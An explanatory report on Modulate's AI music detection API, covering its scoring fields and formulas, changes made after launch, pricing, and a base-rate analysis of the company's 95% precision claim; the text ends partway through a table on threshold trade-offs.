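# Modulate's AI Music Detection API: how it works and how well its claims are supported

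## Modulate, generated music and the launch of June 2026

AI Music Detection is a commercial service that estimates whether an AI model produced the vocals or instruments in a piece of music. Modulate, a voice-analysis company in Boston, launched it on 24 June 2026. In its press release, Modulate (2026) offered the service to streaming platforms, the distributors that deliver artists' recordings to them, labels, publishers, licensing companies and the rights organisations that collect royalties. These businesses receive recordings in bulk, often from people they have never met, and what they pay or permit can depend on how a recording was made.

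The service is an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's and get replies in a fixed format. A distributor's upload system sends an audio file to Modulate's system, which returns a verdict on the whole file and scores for its parts. The distributor then decides whether to label the track, refuse it, send it to a human reviewer or do nothing. Modulate's product page, *AI Music Detection*, lists a price of $0.07 an hour. This presumably means an hour of audio, in which case checking a three-minute song costs about a third of a cent.

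Mike Pappas, Modulate's co-founder and then chief executive, said in the release that the industry had no independent way to check what uploaders told it. "Disclosure is important, but that alone is not enough," he said. He argued that existing methods all rely on someone marking a track properly at the source, and that a platform that relies only on uploaders' disclosures cannot manage the volume now arriving. In his view, detection supplies a separate signal because it works from the sound.

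The trade press largely repeated Modulate's account. SiliconANGLE's *Modulate launches AI music detection as synthetic tracks flood streaming* (2026) gave the clearest short description of the product and attributed the headline figure of 95% precision to the company's internal testing. Hypebot's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* (2026) discussed the launch alongside the roughly 75,000 generated tracks that the French streaming service Deezer says it receives every day. Neither outlet reported testing the product itself.

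Modulate was not the first company to sell an AI music detector. Deezer had built one for its own catalogue, and Terroy (2026), in *Deezer launches free AI music detector for users of major streaming platforms*, reported for Reuters on 11 June that Deezer was licensing the technology to the wider industry and had opened a free tool to the public. Modulate's claim to novelty therefore rests mainly on separate scores for vocals and instruments and on fewer false alarms, rather than on offering an independent check. To support this claim, the product page compares Modulate's detector side by side with an "Industry Standard", but it names no competitor, so readers cannot check the comparison.

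### What a generator makes

A generator is a model or service that produces music, usually from a written prompt. Suno and Udio are familiar examples. Suno users type a prompt and get a complete song in seconds, without needing to play an instrument or know music theory, according to Lazarus (2026) in *Fortune*. By July 2026, Suno had more than 100 million lifetime users, including 2 million paying subscribers, and about $300 million in annual recurring revenue.

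Modulate's press release cited Suno's growth as a reason for the product but got Suno's valuation wrong. The release gave $4.5 billion, while SiliconANGLE reported $5.4 billion the same morning. The higher figure is correct. In *The Next Chapter for Suno*, Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), announced on 3 June that the company had raised over $400 million at a "post-money" valuation of $5.4 billion, which includes the new cash. Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised Suno on the deal, published the same figure. Nor can $4.5 billion be the value before the investment, which would be about $5 billion. Somebody probably swapped two digits. The error has no bearing on how well the detector works, but it suggests that nobody checked the release carefully.

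People use the phrase "AI music" for very different things. *Generated AI Music is Going Mainstream. Detection Should, Too* (Pappas, 2026), an essay published on launch day, describes a range. At one end are tools that help a human musician, such as software for mastering (the final polish of a recording) or for suggesting lyrics. At the other end, somebody types a prompt, downloads a finished song and uploads it under an artist's name. Pappas cites a 2025 survey by the music-software company LANDR in which 87% of artists used AI somewhere in their work. If any use of AI made a song "AI music", the label would apply to nearly everything and listeners would learn very little from it.

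From here on, this report uses "generated music" in a narrower sense, to mean audio that an AI model produced rather than audio that people recorded or programmed. Pappas's list of in-between cases includes a real singer performing AI-written lyrics and a human voice over an AI-made backing. The backing is generated music, but the song with AI lyrics is not, because a person sang it, and a detector that analyzes audio would have nothing to detect. The definition also doesn't depend on permission. Shulman said that Suno would soon release its first model developed in partnership with the music industry. Songs from that model will count as generated music, as will songs from a model whose makers asked no one's permission, and correctly identifying either will not settle whether anyone had the right to make it.

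A track can also be partly generated. Producers build recordings out of stems, separable layers such as the drums, the bass or the voice, which they can replace one at a time. Only two stems matter for Modulate's purposes, the vocals and the accompaniment. A hybrid track mixes human-made and generated stems or sections, such as a generated voice over a real band or a recorded song with a generated bridge. A single yes or no describes such a track poorly. If a songwriter played every instrument but used a generated voice for the singing, either answer would mislabel part of the track.

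Modulate divided the work among three models. According to SiliconANGLE, one classifies each slice of audio as music, speech or both, another estimates whether the vocals are generated, and the third does the same for the instruments. The customer gets separate scores for vocals and instruments, along with the part of the track each score applies to.

### Declared, marked or detected

A streaming service has roughly three ways to learn where a track came from. It can ask the uploader, look for a mark that the generator was designed to leave, or analyze the audio.

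Asking suppliers whether they used AI is the cheapest method, and most of the industry's effort so far has gone into it. Pappas's essay describes the main schemes. DDEX, a consortium that has set standards for the data accompanying digital music since 2006, formed a working group in April 2025 so that creators could declare AI involvement in the delivery data that carries titles and credits. Spotify has backed a related credits standard. In March 2026, Apple Music introduced "Transparency Tags" for artwork, recordings, compositions and videos. The tags are optional for labels and distributors now but will eventually be required for new content. Even then, suppliers will fill in the tags themselves, so those who want to hide a recording's origin can leave them blank or lie.

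In principle, a platform can identify generated music without relying on the uploader's honesty if the company behind the generator marks each file. The company can attach metadata (text that travels with the audio) or embed a watermark, a pattern in the sound that software can read but listeners do not notice. Such a mark is almost conclusive evidence that the music was generated, but a missing mark is very weak evidence that it wasn't, because some generators may not add one and metadata often disappears when somebody exports the file in another format. Watermarks are harder to lose than metadata, but they also depend on the generator's maker choosing to add them.

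A detector estimates from the audio alone whether music was generated by AI, so it can in principle catch a track even if the uploader disclosed nothing and the generator left no deliberate mark. Its estimates will sometimes be wrong, and a musician whose human-made recording is flagged then has to answer a false accusation. It also can't detect things that leave no trace in the sound, such as AI-written lyrics or a generated cover image, which a truthful declaration can cover.

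Modulate sells detection, so its chief executive, Pappas, has a commercial reason to find declarations of AI use inadequate, but the argument holds up well enough regardless of who makes it. Declarations work when people have a reason to make them, and the people Pappas is most worried about have strong reasons not to. They generate songs by the hundred, upload them under invented artist names and use bots to stream them, drawing royalties from a pool that all artists share. Pappas concluded that the industry likely needs both declarations and detection, which seems right. That supports having a detector that works, but only measurements can show whether Modulate's does.

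### How to count a detector's mistakes

Those measurements come in several kinds, and companies and researchers do not always choose the same ones. An invented example keeps them apart. Suppose a service screens 100 tracks, of which 20 are generated and 80 are human-made, and its detector sorts them like this:

| | Flagged as generated | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Generated tracks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
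| Human-made tracks | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| All tracks | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged tracks that are generated. The detector flagged 24 tracks and was right about 18, a precision of 75%. Recall is the share of generated tracks that the detector flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of human-made tracks that it wrongly flags, here 6 of 80, or 7.5%. Accuracy is the share of all tracks that it sorts correctly. It is 92% here, which can sound good even though six musicians had their tracks wrongly flagged.

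The six wrongly flagged tracks both lower precision and raise the false positive rate, so the two measures are easy to confuse. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 75%, and it matters to a reviewer deciding whether to trust a flag. A musician about to upload a song would care more about the false positive rate, the chance that a human-made track is wrongly flagged, which is only 7.5%.

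The number that links the two is the base rate, the share of all screened tracks that are generated. In the table it is 20%. Suppose the same detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, now screens 1,000 tracks from a catalogue where only 4% are generated. It flags 36 of the 40 generated tracks. It also flags 72 of the 960 human-made ones. Of its 108 flags, 36 are right, and precision has dropped from 75% to 33% although the detector has not changed at all. In general:

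precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [(recall × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

Modulate's 95% is a precision figure, so it depends on the mix of tracks tested as well as on the detector. Estimating the detector's precision on another catalogue requires its recall and false positive rate, or enough detail about the original test to work them out.

Customers can also trade one kind of mistake for another. A detector normally produces a score, and a track that scores above a chosen threshold is treated as generated. If the service in the example raises its threshold, it might flag only 12 of the 20 generated tracks and 1 of the 80 human-made ones. Precision would then rise to 92% and recall would fall to 60%. The best setting depends on the customer. *How to Detect AI-Generated Music with the Modulate API* (Ennis, 2026), a tutorial published the day after the launch, gives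 the example of a distributor screening millions of uploads, which may care most about never accusing a human artist. A rights team checking a handful of tracks may prefer to catch everything suspicious and have people sort out the errors. Modulate lets customers set separate thresholds for vocals and instruments.

### From voice changing to music

Modulate's early work was on changing voices and had nothing to do with streaming catalogues. Carter Huffman had an idea for a perfect voice changer and took it to Pappas, a close friend from their undergraduate years at MIT. According to Modulate's company history, *Unlocking the Power of Voice*, the two incorporated in 2017 and began working full-time the next year, with no capital or revenue. Takahashi, who covers the games industry for GamesBeat, reported in February 2019 that they had raised $2 million to build "voice skins", which change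 how a player sounds in an online game.

Players had a more pressing use for the technology. In the Pulse 2.0 interview *Modulate*, Pappas said its potential to protect people from abuse over their age or gender stood out. This led the company into moderation, and in December 2020 it launched ToxMod, which scans voice chat in games for toxic speech. The makers of *Call of Duty* and *Grand Theft Auto Online* later began using it.

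Modulate developed the engine behind ToxMod into Velma, the platform on which the music detector now runs. When Modulate (2026) announced Velma 2.0 in January 2026, it described what it calls an Ensemble Listening Model. In this design, over 100 small models each analyse one aspect of a recording, such as emotion, pauses, background noise or signs of a synthetic voice, and a coordinating layer aligns their outputs in time and combines them. The usual alternative is to transcribe the speech and pass the text to a language model, which loses the tone of voice. Modulate's claims about how far Velma outperforms that approach come from its own benchmarks.

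In spring 2026 Modulate added Velma Deepfake Detect, an API that looks for synthetic speech in phone calls and other recordings. According to Smart Customer Service, it handles complete files or live streams, scores each segment separately and gives probabilities that customers can set their own thresholds on, much like the music product. It is less obvious that skill at detecting synthetic speech transfers to music, though music would be a natural next step. A recording of a singer and band, with the pitch corrected and the whole mix compressed, is a very different signal from a call to a bank. In the June release Modulate described its tools as "battle-tested in real-world environments", but the environments it described were online games, where people talk.

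Music has since had little place in how Modulate presents itself. On 21 July, four weeks after the launch, Modulate (2026) announced its plans for the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas and listed the business uses of its technology: supervising AI voice agents, customer experience, fraud prevention, trust and safety, compliance and conversational intelligence. On 28 September the company raised $25 million from Future Ventures, Hyperplane and Lakestar. Dina (2026) reported in *Modulate raises $25M to sell AI that listens to voice calls* that this brought its total funding to $60 million. By then Huffman, who was still chief technology officer in July, had taken over as chief executive, and Pappas had become chairman.

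Dina listed fraud detection, supervision of voice agents, and trust and safety as the uses for Velma. *Modulate raises $25M for native AI-based frontier audio* (Takahashi, 2026) gave a longer list, from protecting healthcare institutions against deepfake callers to stopping the grooming of children in voice conversations. It also noted first places on public benchmarks for transcription and speech deepfake detection. Neither list includes music detection or a music customer. This is only weak evidence of slow sales, since the product was three months old and labels may prefer to keep such contracts private. In June, Modulate had reported "early market interest" from major labels and distribution platforms, without naming any.

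## How the API works, according to its documentation

To check a song, a distributor sends Modulate only the audio file, and doesn't have to name the artist, the genre or the generator it suspects. If the sample in Modulate's documentation is typical, the verdict and scores come back in a second or two. The documentation explains in some detail what the scores mean, but has very little on how Modulate built or trained the models that produce them.

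### From a file to a verdict

The batch mode, which handles complete files, accepts 96 file extensions and rejects anything over 100 MB. That limit is generous for MP3s but tight for uncompressed audio. A stereo WAV file at CD quality takes up about 10 MB a minute, so it can run a little under ten minutes. At 24 bits and 96,000 samples a second, a high-resolution studio format, it can run only about three minutes, which is shorter than many songs. According to Ennis, customers with larger files can contact Modulate's sales team. They can also convert the file to a smaller format, though Modulate gives no figures on whether conversion affects the scores.

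The three models then analyze the audio. Modulate also sells a standalone music-and-speech model, which is probably the same as the first of the three or closely related to it. According to Modulate's *Music & Speech Detection*, the standalone model divides a recording into 192-millisecond frames and gives each frame independent probabilities for music and speech, so a singer over a backing track scores high on both.

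The vocal and instrumental models estimate their probabilities over four-second windows. The API returns `null` (no value) for the vocal probability if a window has too little singing, and for the instrumental probability if the window is mostly silent. A vocal probability near zero means that the model detected a voice and classified it as human, while `null` means that it made no classification. Modulate doesn't publish how much singing a window needs, and Ennis mentions only "a set value".

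The documentation doesn't make clear how the vocal model handles a voice and a band sounding at once. Modulate's *AI Music Detection Streaming*, the specification for live audio, describes a confidence score averaged over "separated-audio frames". This suggests that the software separates the voice from the accompaniment before scoring it, at least for the final scores of a live stream. The phrase appears nowhere else in the documentation, and experiments would be needed to establish how reliably any detector can separate the voice and accompaniment in a hybrid track.

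In his launch essay, Pappas called detectors that look for the known errors of particular generators "brittle". He wrote that Modulate's model instead relies on an understanding of all the ways authentic audio can sound under different conditions, and identifies generated music because it falls outside that range. He gave no technical detail, but if his description is accurate, the detector should fail on human-made recordings that sound unlike most others.

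Finally, the system combines its results into a clip-level verdict, which takes one of three values:

- `ai-vocal-music`: generated music with a synthetic voice
- `ai-instrumental`: generated instrumental music with no detectable synthetic voice
- `not-ai-music`: no sign of generated music

Three labels are too few for hybrid tracks. A generated voice over a real band gets the same `ai-vocal-music` label as a song made entirely by Suno, because Modulate's definition covers both. For a human singer over a generated backing, `ai-instrumental` seems the closest fit, but someone who saw only that label might think the track had no singing. Customers have to look at the separate scores to tell these cases apart. They can't work out the label from those scores, because Modulate doesn't publish the rule it uses.

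### The fields in a reply

The batch mode returns twelve fields. The last column below gives the values in Modulate's sample reply.

| Field | Meaning | Sample |
|---|---|---:|
| `filename` | Name of the uploaded file | my_audio.mp3 |
| `duration_s` | Length in seconds | 89.28 |
| `primary_verdict` | Clip-level verdict | ai-vocal-music |
| `vocal_percentage` | Average share of the audio that contains vocals | 87.5 |
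| `vocal_ai_percentage` | Score for generated vocals, relative to the whole clip | 56.5 |
| `vocal_ai_confidence` | Average confidence over windows with a vocal score | 0.96 |
| `instrumental_percentage` | Average share of the audio that contains instruments | 64.3 |
| `instrumental_ai_percentage` | Score for generated instruments, averaged over scored windows | 10.5 |
| `instrumental_ai_confidence` | Average confidence over windows with an instrumental score | 0.95 |
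| `silence_percentage` | Average share with neither vocals nor instruments | 3.51 |
| `latency_ms` | Processing time in milliseconds | 1,333 |
| `windows` | Scores for each four-second window | (a list) |

Each entry in the `windows` list has a start time, an end time and the shares of vocals, instruments and silence in that window. It also has separate probability and confidence values for generated vocals and generated instruments.

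`vocal_percentage` and `vocal_ai_percentage` are easy to confuse. The first measures how much of the audio contains a voice, and the second measures the degree to which the clip's vocals seem AI-generated. Modulate gives the example of a track that is 90% vocal and 5% AI-vocal, which means a human sings through most of it. The shares of vocals and instruments can add up to more than 100%, as they do in the sample, because people usually sing while instruments are playing.

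The confidence fields could lead to a worse mistake. In the sample, the instruments have an AI score of 10.5% and a confidence of 0.95. Modulate's example code prints this as "Instrumental AI: 10.5% (95% confidence)", which a hurried reviewer could take to mean a 95% chance that AI made the instrumental part. The 95% is actually the model's confidence in its estimates, most of which indicate human-made instruments.

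### Working out the vocal score

The vocal score depends on two things at once: how likely the singing is to be generated, and how much singing there is. Modulate's *AI Music Detection Batch*, the technical specification for uploaded files, defines it as each scored window's "probability-weighted duration" as a percentage of the full clip. Written out:

vocal score = 100 × (sum of probability × duration over the scored windows) ÷ (duration of the whole clip)

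Take a 12-second clip with three windows, whose vocal probabilities are 0.97, `null` and 0.60.

| Window | Vocal probability | Probability × 4 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0–4 seconds | 0.97 | 3.88 |
| 4–8 seconds | `null` | 0 |
| 8–12 seconds | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| Total | | 6.28 |

The score is 6.28 ÷ 12, or 52%. The middle window adds four seconds to the denominator but nothing to the numerator. Without it, the score would be 6.28 ÷ 8, or 79%.

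Modulate chose this formula so that a mostly instrumental clip with one short burst of synthetic singing would not come out as overwhelmingly AI-vocal. That is sensible enough, but the formula also gives low vocal scores to fully generated songs with long instrumental passages. A three-minute song has 45 windows. If 18 of them contain enough singing to score, and the model gives each of those a probability of 0.95, the vocal score is only 38%. Even a probability of 1 for each would give a score of only 40%, because those windows make up 40% of the song.

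A song with singing in all 45 windows, each with a 0.38 probability of being synthetic, also scores 38%. The two songs get the same summary score, even though the model rates the first voice as almost certainly synthetic and the second as more likely human.

The instrumental score doesn't have this problem because its calculation leaves out windows that are mostly silent. If the three windows in the 12-second example held instrumental probabilities instead, with the `null` marking a silent stretch, the score would be 79%. A score of 50% can therefore mean different things in the two fields. Customers can get a comparable vocal figure by averaging the non-`null` vocal probabilities in the `windows` list. For the generated song with the guitar solo, that average is 0.95, which is a much better summary of the model's results.

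### A closer look at the sample reply

Modulate's sample clip is 89.28 seconds long, or 22 full windows, and its vocal score is 56.5%. Several patterns could produce that score. One is 13 windows with a probability of about 0.97 and nine with no vocal score, which would mean a synthetic voice sings for a little over half the clip. Another is 13 windows near 0.97 and eight near zero, which would mean the voice sounds synthetic in some places and human in others. The second fits the rest of the reply better, since vocals fill 87.5% of the audio and few windows should have gone unscored. A reviewer would need the full list of windows to tell which pattern occurred, but the documentation prints only two of the 22.

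Those two windows raise a question about the confidence scores. In the first, the instruments have an AI probability of 0.42 and a confidence of 0.16. In the second, the probability is 0.88 and the confidence 0.76. Both confidences are what you get by taking the distance between the probability and 0.5 and doubling it:

2 × |0.42 − 0.5| = 0.16

2 × |0.88 − 0.5| = 0.76

If this holds generally, the instrumental confidence of a window adds no information, because anyone could calculate it from the probability. This is an inference from two sample values, as Modulate doesn't publish a formula. A useful confidence score would help a reviewer identify recordings that are too noisy or unusual for the model to classify reliably. A score calculated only from the probability can't do this, because a model that wrongly gave a strange recording a probability of 0.98 would still report a confidence of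 0.96.

The vocal confidence seems to follow a different rule. The only vocal window in the sample has a probability of 0.97 and a confidence of 0.97, but the doubling formula would give 0.94. Vocal and instrumental confidence scores may therefore not be comparable.

Modulate appears to have assembled the sample partly by hand, so it is good evidence of the format of a reply but weak evidence of how the detector behaves on real music. In the batch version, vocals fill 100% of the first window and instruments 79%. In the streaming version of what looks like the same clip, the first window has 87.5% vocals and 64.3% instruments, which are exactly the averages for the whole clip. The summary scores are also identical to those that Ennis printed in June, even though Modulate has since changed how it scores windows.

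### Uploaded files and live streams

In batch mode, the customer sends one file through an ordinary web upload and gets one reply. Streaming mode uses a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both sides can keep sending data. The customer sends audio in pieces of any size, and Modulate's server returns a message for each completed four-second window. When the customer signals the end of the audio, the server analyzes whatever is left, sends a final message with the verdict for the whole clip, and closes the connection.

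By October 2026, Modulate's documentation said that the closing message in streaming mode contains an instrumental score calculated afresh from all the audio received, which gives the model far more to work with than four seconds at a time. Batch mode averages the scores of the individual windows, according to its specification. In the sample replies, for clips with the same length and vocal score, the instruments score 10.5% in batch mode and 41.8% in streaming mode. With a cutoff of 40%, the same backing track would pass in batch mode and fail in streaming mode. The size of the gap may mean little, given how the samples were put together, but the two methods are different enough that a customer shouldn't carry a threshold over from one mode to the other.

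Batch and streaming modes also define the vocal score differently. In batch mode, each window counts in proportion to its probability. The streaming specification describes the percentage of the clip "classified as" generated vocals, which suggests that each piece of audio counts fully or not at all. If the cutoff were 0.5, the three windows in the 12-second example would score 67% instead of 52%. In streaming mode, the confidence field is zero for a clip with no generated vocals, whereas batch mode can return a high confidence for a voice that the model classifies as human.

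Modulate's *Which API should I use?* recommends batch mode for screening uploads and says that the clip-level verdict is more accurate than the window scores. This is slightly odd for instruments, because the batch score is an average of four-second window scores, which Modulate describes as less accurate "by construction". Averaging cancels out random errors, but it doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake in every window, as it might with an unusual synthesizer that plays throughout. The batch verdict may also draw on an analysis of the whole file, but the documentation doesn't mention one.

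A live radio broadcast doesn't end, so it would never trigger the closing message. Anyone monitoring one has to rely on the weaker window scores or cut the broadcast into pieces, preferably one per song, so that a single verdict doesn't cover several songs or a mix of music and speech.

### What Modulate changed after the launch

Modulate's current documentation describes a slightly different detector from the one the company launched. In his June tutorial, Ennis explained that the system sent windows with enough singing to the vocal model and the rest to the instrumental model. By October, the documentation described vocals and instruments as scored "independently per window rather than routed to one or the other". Copies of Modulate's API reference from 3 November and its main guide from 22 November describe the same independent scoring.

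The change matters most for songs in which a human sings over a generated backing. Suppose a three-minute song has singing in 40 of its 45 windows. Under the June design, the instrumental model would have examined only the five windows without singing, so the generated backing in the other 40 would have gone unscored. Under the newer design, the model can score all 45.

This casts some doubt on a claim, reported by SiliconANGLE at the launch, that the API could flag a song that paired an AI vocal with a real backing track, "or the reverse". The June design was well suited to detecting AI vocals, but it could detect an AI backing track behind a real vocal only from passages where nobody was singing, which are short in many pop songs. This also means that the 95% precision figure Modulate published at the launch may describe a version of the detector that customers no longer use.

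Streaming changed in a similar way. In a 28 July copy of Modulate's documentation, live windows included only vocal scores, and the instrumental score came at the end of the stream. By October, each live window could include both.

Modulate has not updated all its pages to match its technical documentation. On 23 November, its *Model Pricing* page still described windows as "routed" to one kind of detection or the other. It also listed one-minute windows for instruments in streaming mode, while the documentation gives four seconds. Modulate's other price list advertises independent scoring of every four-second window. The documentation is probably right, because it is the most detailed source and its sample includes a window with both scores.

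### Who sets the thresholds

The documentation lists no threshold setting that customers can send with their audio. The batch mode accepts only the audio file, and the streaming mode takes only an account key and the audio format. However, Modulate's product page advertises "tunable thresholds" and contrasts them with an industry standard of "fixed or not offered". Ennis went further and called thresholds "a request-time parameter", which would mean that the customer sends them with the file.

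Later in the same tutorial, Ennis explains that customers have to apply their own logic to the scores the API returns. For example, a distributor might send a track to a human reviewer only when the verdict is `ai-vocal-music` and the average vocal probability is above 0.9. This is useful and allows separate cutoffs for vocals and instruments, though any detector that returns a numerical score lets customers set their own cutoffs.

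Modulate sets the cutoff for the verdict, and customers can't adjust it. A distributor that finds the verdict too harsh on human musicians can only override it, against Modulate's advice to use the verdict when judging a whole song. The obvious replacement, a cutoff on the vocal score, has the flaw described above, since a 50% cutoff would pass the generated song with the guitar solo, which scores 38%. Modulate publishes no figures for how precision and recall change with the cutoff, so customers who want to choose one sensibly need to test the API themselves on songs whose origin they know.

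Ennis suggests that developers could "flag the chorus, ignore the verses", but he also warns that scores for single windows are noisier than the overall result and shouldn't serve as a pass or fail on their own. A 20-second chorus is only five windows long, so the warning seems the better advice.

### The mistakes Modulate admits to

Ennis listed three known gaps the day after the launch. The first is generated choirs and background vocals, which the system doesn't always recognize as vocals. When it misses a choir, the vocal model never scores those windows, and under the formula they lower the vocal score. The instrumental model may still detect the track as AI-generated, but the system could then label generated choral music `ai-instrumental`.

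The second gap is a generated backing track under a genuine live performance. The June design probably explains part of this, since the system didn't score the backing in any window with enough singing. Independent scoring removes that obstacle, but the instrumental model may still fail to recognize the backing beneath a loud human voice. Neither gap appears in the October documentation. Modulate may have fixed them or left them out, and it has published no test that shows which.

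The third gap, and the most serious for musicians, is that the API sometimes labels heavily processed or high-production tracks as AI-generated when people made them. Modulate still acknowledges this in its main guide as of 22 November, calling it "a known gap targeted by future model updates". It doesn't say how often the error happens or how much processing causes it. "High-production" could describe a large part of commercial pop, in which engineers routinely correct vocal pitch and compress the whole mix.

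On the product page, Modulate says that it trained the detector to catch generated music "without the false positives", and that other detectors frequently produce false positives on autotune and compression. Pappas wrote in his essay that the model "isn't fooled by autotune or heavy compression". His statement might be accurate if the detector handles ordinary processing and fails only on extreme cases. Even then, the product page's claim would be wrong, because the detector would still sometimes flag human-made tracks.

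The slogan was also a later addition. In a copy of its product page from 23 June, the day before the launch, Modulate promised only to "reduce false positives", and the comparison table had no row for accuracy. Modulate strengthened the claim at some point after that, while its engineers' documentation kept warning customers about the same error. Where the two conflict, the documentation deserves more trust, because companies have little reason to invent a weakness in their own product and developers who use the API will soon discover whether the warning is true.

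It also fits Pappas's description of the method. If the detector learns the range of authentic sound and flags whatever falls outside it, then extreme processing should make it more likely to flag a human-made track by mistake.

### What it costs

Modulate charges the $0.07 per hour of audio processed, according to its price list. Batch and streaming cost the same, and larger customers can get volume discounts. At the list price, monitoring a radio station around the clock costs $1.68 a day.

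For a whole streaming service, take about 170,000 uploads a day, the total implied by Deezer's published figures, and assume that each lasts three and a half minutes:

170,000 × 3.5 minutes = 595,000 minutes, or about 9,900 hours

9,900 hours × $0.07 = about $700 a day

That is roughly $250,000 a year. Checking an existing catalogue of 100 million songs of the same length would have a one-time cost of about $410,000. Modulate charges a minimum of five cents per request for its speech deepfake detector but lists no such minimum for music. If the same minimum applied to music, the daily bill would be $8,500, about twelve times as much.

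Speed doesn't look like an obstacle either. In the sample reply, 89 seconds of audio took 1.3 seconds to process, about 67 times faster than playing it. At that rate, six or seven requests running in parallel all day could handle the full 9,900 hours, not counting upload time. Modulate limits how many requests a customer can run at once but doesn't publish the limit for this model.

Reviewing flagged tracks could easily cost a service more than using the API. By Deezer's figures, about 95,000 of the 170,000 tracks uploaded daily are not fully AI-generated. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of those, the service would have 950 extra tracks to review every day. Reviewing them would cost more than the API if each review cost more than about 73 cents, which pays for about two minutes of work at $20 an hour.

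New accounts get 1,000 free credits, according to Modulate's *Build Audio Projects With the Industry's Most Capable API*. At 100 credits to the dollar, these are worth $10, enough to analyze about 140 hours of music, or some 2,400 songs. An outside researcher could therefore run a fair-sized test of the detector without paying Modulate.

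## The company's own test: 95% precision across 76 genres

Modulate has published only one performance figure for its music detector: 95% precision across 76 genres, meaning that about 95 of every 100 flags were correct. The figure appeared in the launch release and comes from internal testing against "leading music generation models, including Suno 5.5".

The 95% precision figure appears under the heading "Highest Accuracy Detection of AI-Generated Music", but the release gives no accuracy figure and no results for other detectors, so it doesn't support the word "highest". Modulate also claimed that the model can tell generated music from digitally altered human recordings, but it didn't publish the false positive rate on heavily processed songs that would be needed to support this.

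No fuller figures have followed. In November, Modulate's product page still had no numbers on accuracy, and neither did its API reference.

### What the release leaves out

The most important omission is recall, the share of generated tracks that the detector catches. Suppose a test contains 1,000 generated tracks, and the detector flags only 20 tracks, 19 of them correctly. Its precision is 95%, but it has missed 981 generated tracks. The published precision figure doesn't rule out recall this low.

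Modulate also left out the number of tracks. If the detector flagged one track in each of the 76 genres and was right about 72 of them, its precision would round to 95%. With a sample that small, the true precision could plausibly be from about 87% to 98%.

"Across 76 genres" is ambiguous too. It could mean that Modulate pooled all the tracks, that it averaged the results for the genres, or that every genre reached 95%. If it's an average, ten genres could have a precision of 80% if the other 66 averaged slightly above 97%. A label that releases only music from one of those ten would get much lower precision than the headline figure.

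It is also unclear whether Modulate scored windows or whole clips. Pappas's examples of hard cases in the release include "a four-second acoustic piano clip", which is exactly one window long. If Modulate scored windows, the test could look large while covering few songs, because 76 three-minute songs contain 3,420 windows. Results for windows from the same song also tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less evidence than results for the same number of separate songs.

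Finally, Modulate named only one generator and didn't say whether the detector had been trained on music from the generators in the test. The release describes the model as "designed to generalize beyond any single AI music generator", but that is a design goal. The obvious check would be to test the detector on music from a generator that wasn't in its training data.

Modulate itself has explained why such a figure deserves caution. In guidance dated 19 August, Modulate (2026) wrote that a company running its own evaluation chooses its own test set, and "that selection is not visible in the published number". It recommended public datasets, metrics chosen before the test and no overlap with the training data. The guidance was for speech products, but the reasoning applies equally well to music. Modulate has also published a test that others can check, a benchmark for transcribing names.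 It made the data free to download and reported the size as 2,151 clips and six hours of audio.

### What 95% could mean in other catalogues

To estimate what Modulate's 95% would mean for a customer's own uploads, write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate in the formula for precision:

precision = *br* ÷ (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The release supplies only the left-hand side. Getting any further takes two assumptions: that half of the tracks in the test were generated, and that the detector caught 90% of those. Neither comes from Modulate, and either could be well off. With *b* = 0.5, the formula reduces to:

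0.95 = *r* ÷ (*r* + *f*), so *f* = *r* ÷ 19

With *r* = 0.9, the false positive rate is about 4.7%. The precision of a detector with those two rates depends on the share of uploads that are generated. If 44% are generated, as at Deezer in April 2026, its precision is about 94%, almost the same as in the test. If 5% are generated, its precision is 50%, so half of its flags are wrong. At 1%, it falls to 16%.

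The assumed recall doesn't affect these percentages. In a balanced test, 95% precision means that the detector is 19 times as likely to flag a generated track as a human-made one, whether it catches 90% of generated tracks or 50%. Precision depends only on that ratio and the base rate.

The assumed mix of generated and human-made tracks matters a great deal, because test sets are often unbalanced. *The AI Music Arms Race* (2025), a study of detection methods, used 20,000 generated tracks and 10,000 human-made ones. The table shows what 95% precision in Modulate's test would imply if the test set had been two-thirds generated, as in that study, or one-fifth generated, again assuming 90% recall.

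| Share of test tracks that were generated | Implied false positive rate | Precision if 44% of uploads are generated | If 5% are | If 1% are |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One-fifth | 1.2% | 98% | 80% | 43% |
| Half | 4.7% | 94% | 50% | 16% |
| Two-thirds | 9.5% | 88% | 33% | 9% |

The same 95% precision could therefore mean a false positive rate of 1% or of nearly 10%. Modulate could settle this by publishing the share of its test tracks that were AI-generated.

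For a service in Deezer's position, the uncertainty has a limited effect on precision, and the rising share of generated uploads improves it. Generated tracks peaked at more than half of Deezer's new uploads in June, according to 凤凰网's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The low base rates matter more for other customers on Modulate's list. A label checking new recordings by artists it has worked with for years might expect very few generated tracks, and so might a licensing company auditing an old catalogue. If that catalogue was recorded entirely before music generators existed, every flag would be wrong.

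This also assumes that the detector makes mistakes at the same rate for all kinds of music, which is probably false. A catalogue of heavily processed pop would presumably produce more false alarms than one of string quartets, even if both contained the same share of AI-generated music.

### Wrong flags against missed tracks

A detector with 94% precision can still make a lot of wrong accusations. If people made all of the roughly 95,000 tracks a day that Deezer doesn't count as fully generated, a false positive rate of 4.7% would produce about 4,500 wrong flags a day, or 1.6 million a year. The detector would also correctly flag 67,500 of the 75,000 generated tracks, so about 94% of its flags would be right. A reviewer who checked them might reasonably conclude that the detector was excellent, despite the number of musicians wrongly accused.

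This is an illustration of scale and not an estimate of Modulate's error rate, since the 4.7% comes from the assumptions above.

A stricter threshold would spare some of those musicians. How many more generated tracks it would miss depends on how far the scores of the two groups overlap, which Modulate hasn't published. One simple model is that the scores of generated and human-made tracks form two bell curves of equal width. If the curves are far enough apart to give 90% recall at a false positive rate of 4.7%, stricter thresholds would have these effects on Deezer's April uploads:

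| False positive rate | Recall | Human-made tracks flagged per day | Generated tracks missed per day | Precision if only 5% of uploads were generated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4.7% | 90% | 4,500 | 7,500 | 50% |
| 1% | 73% | 950 | 20,000 | 79% |
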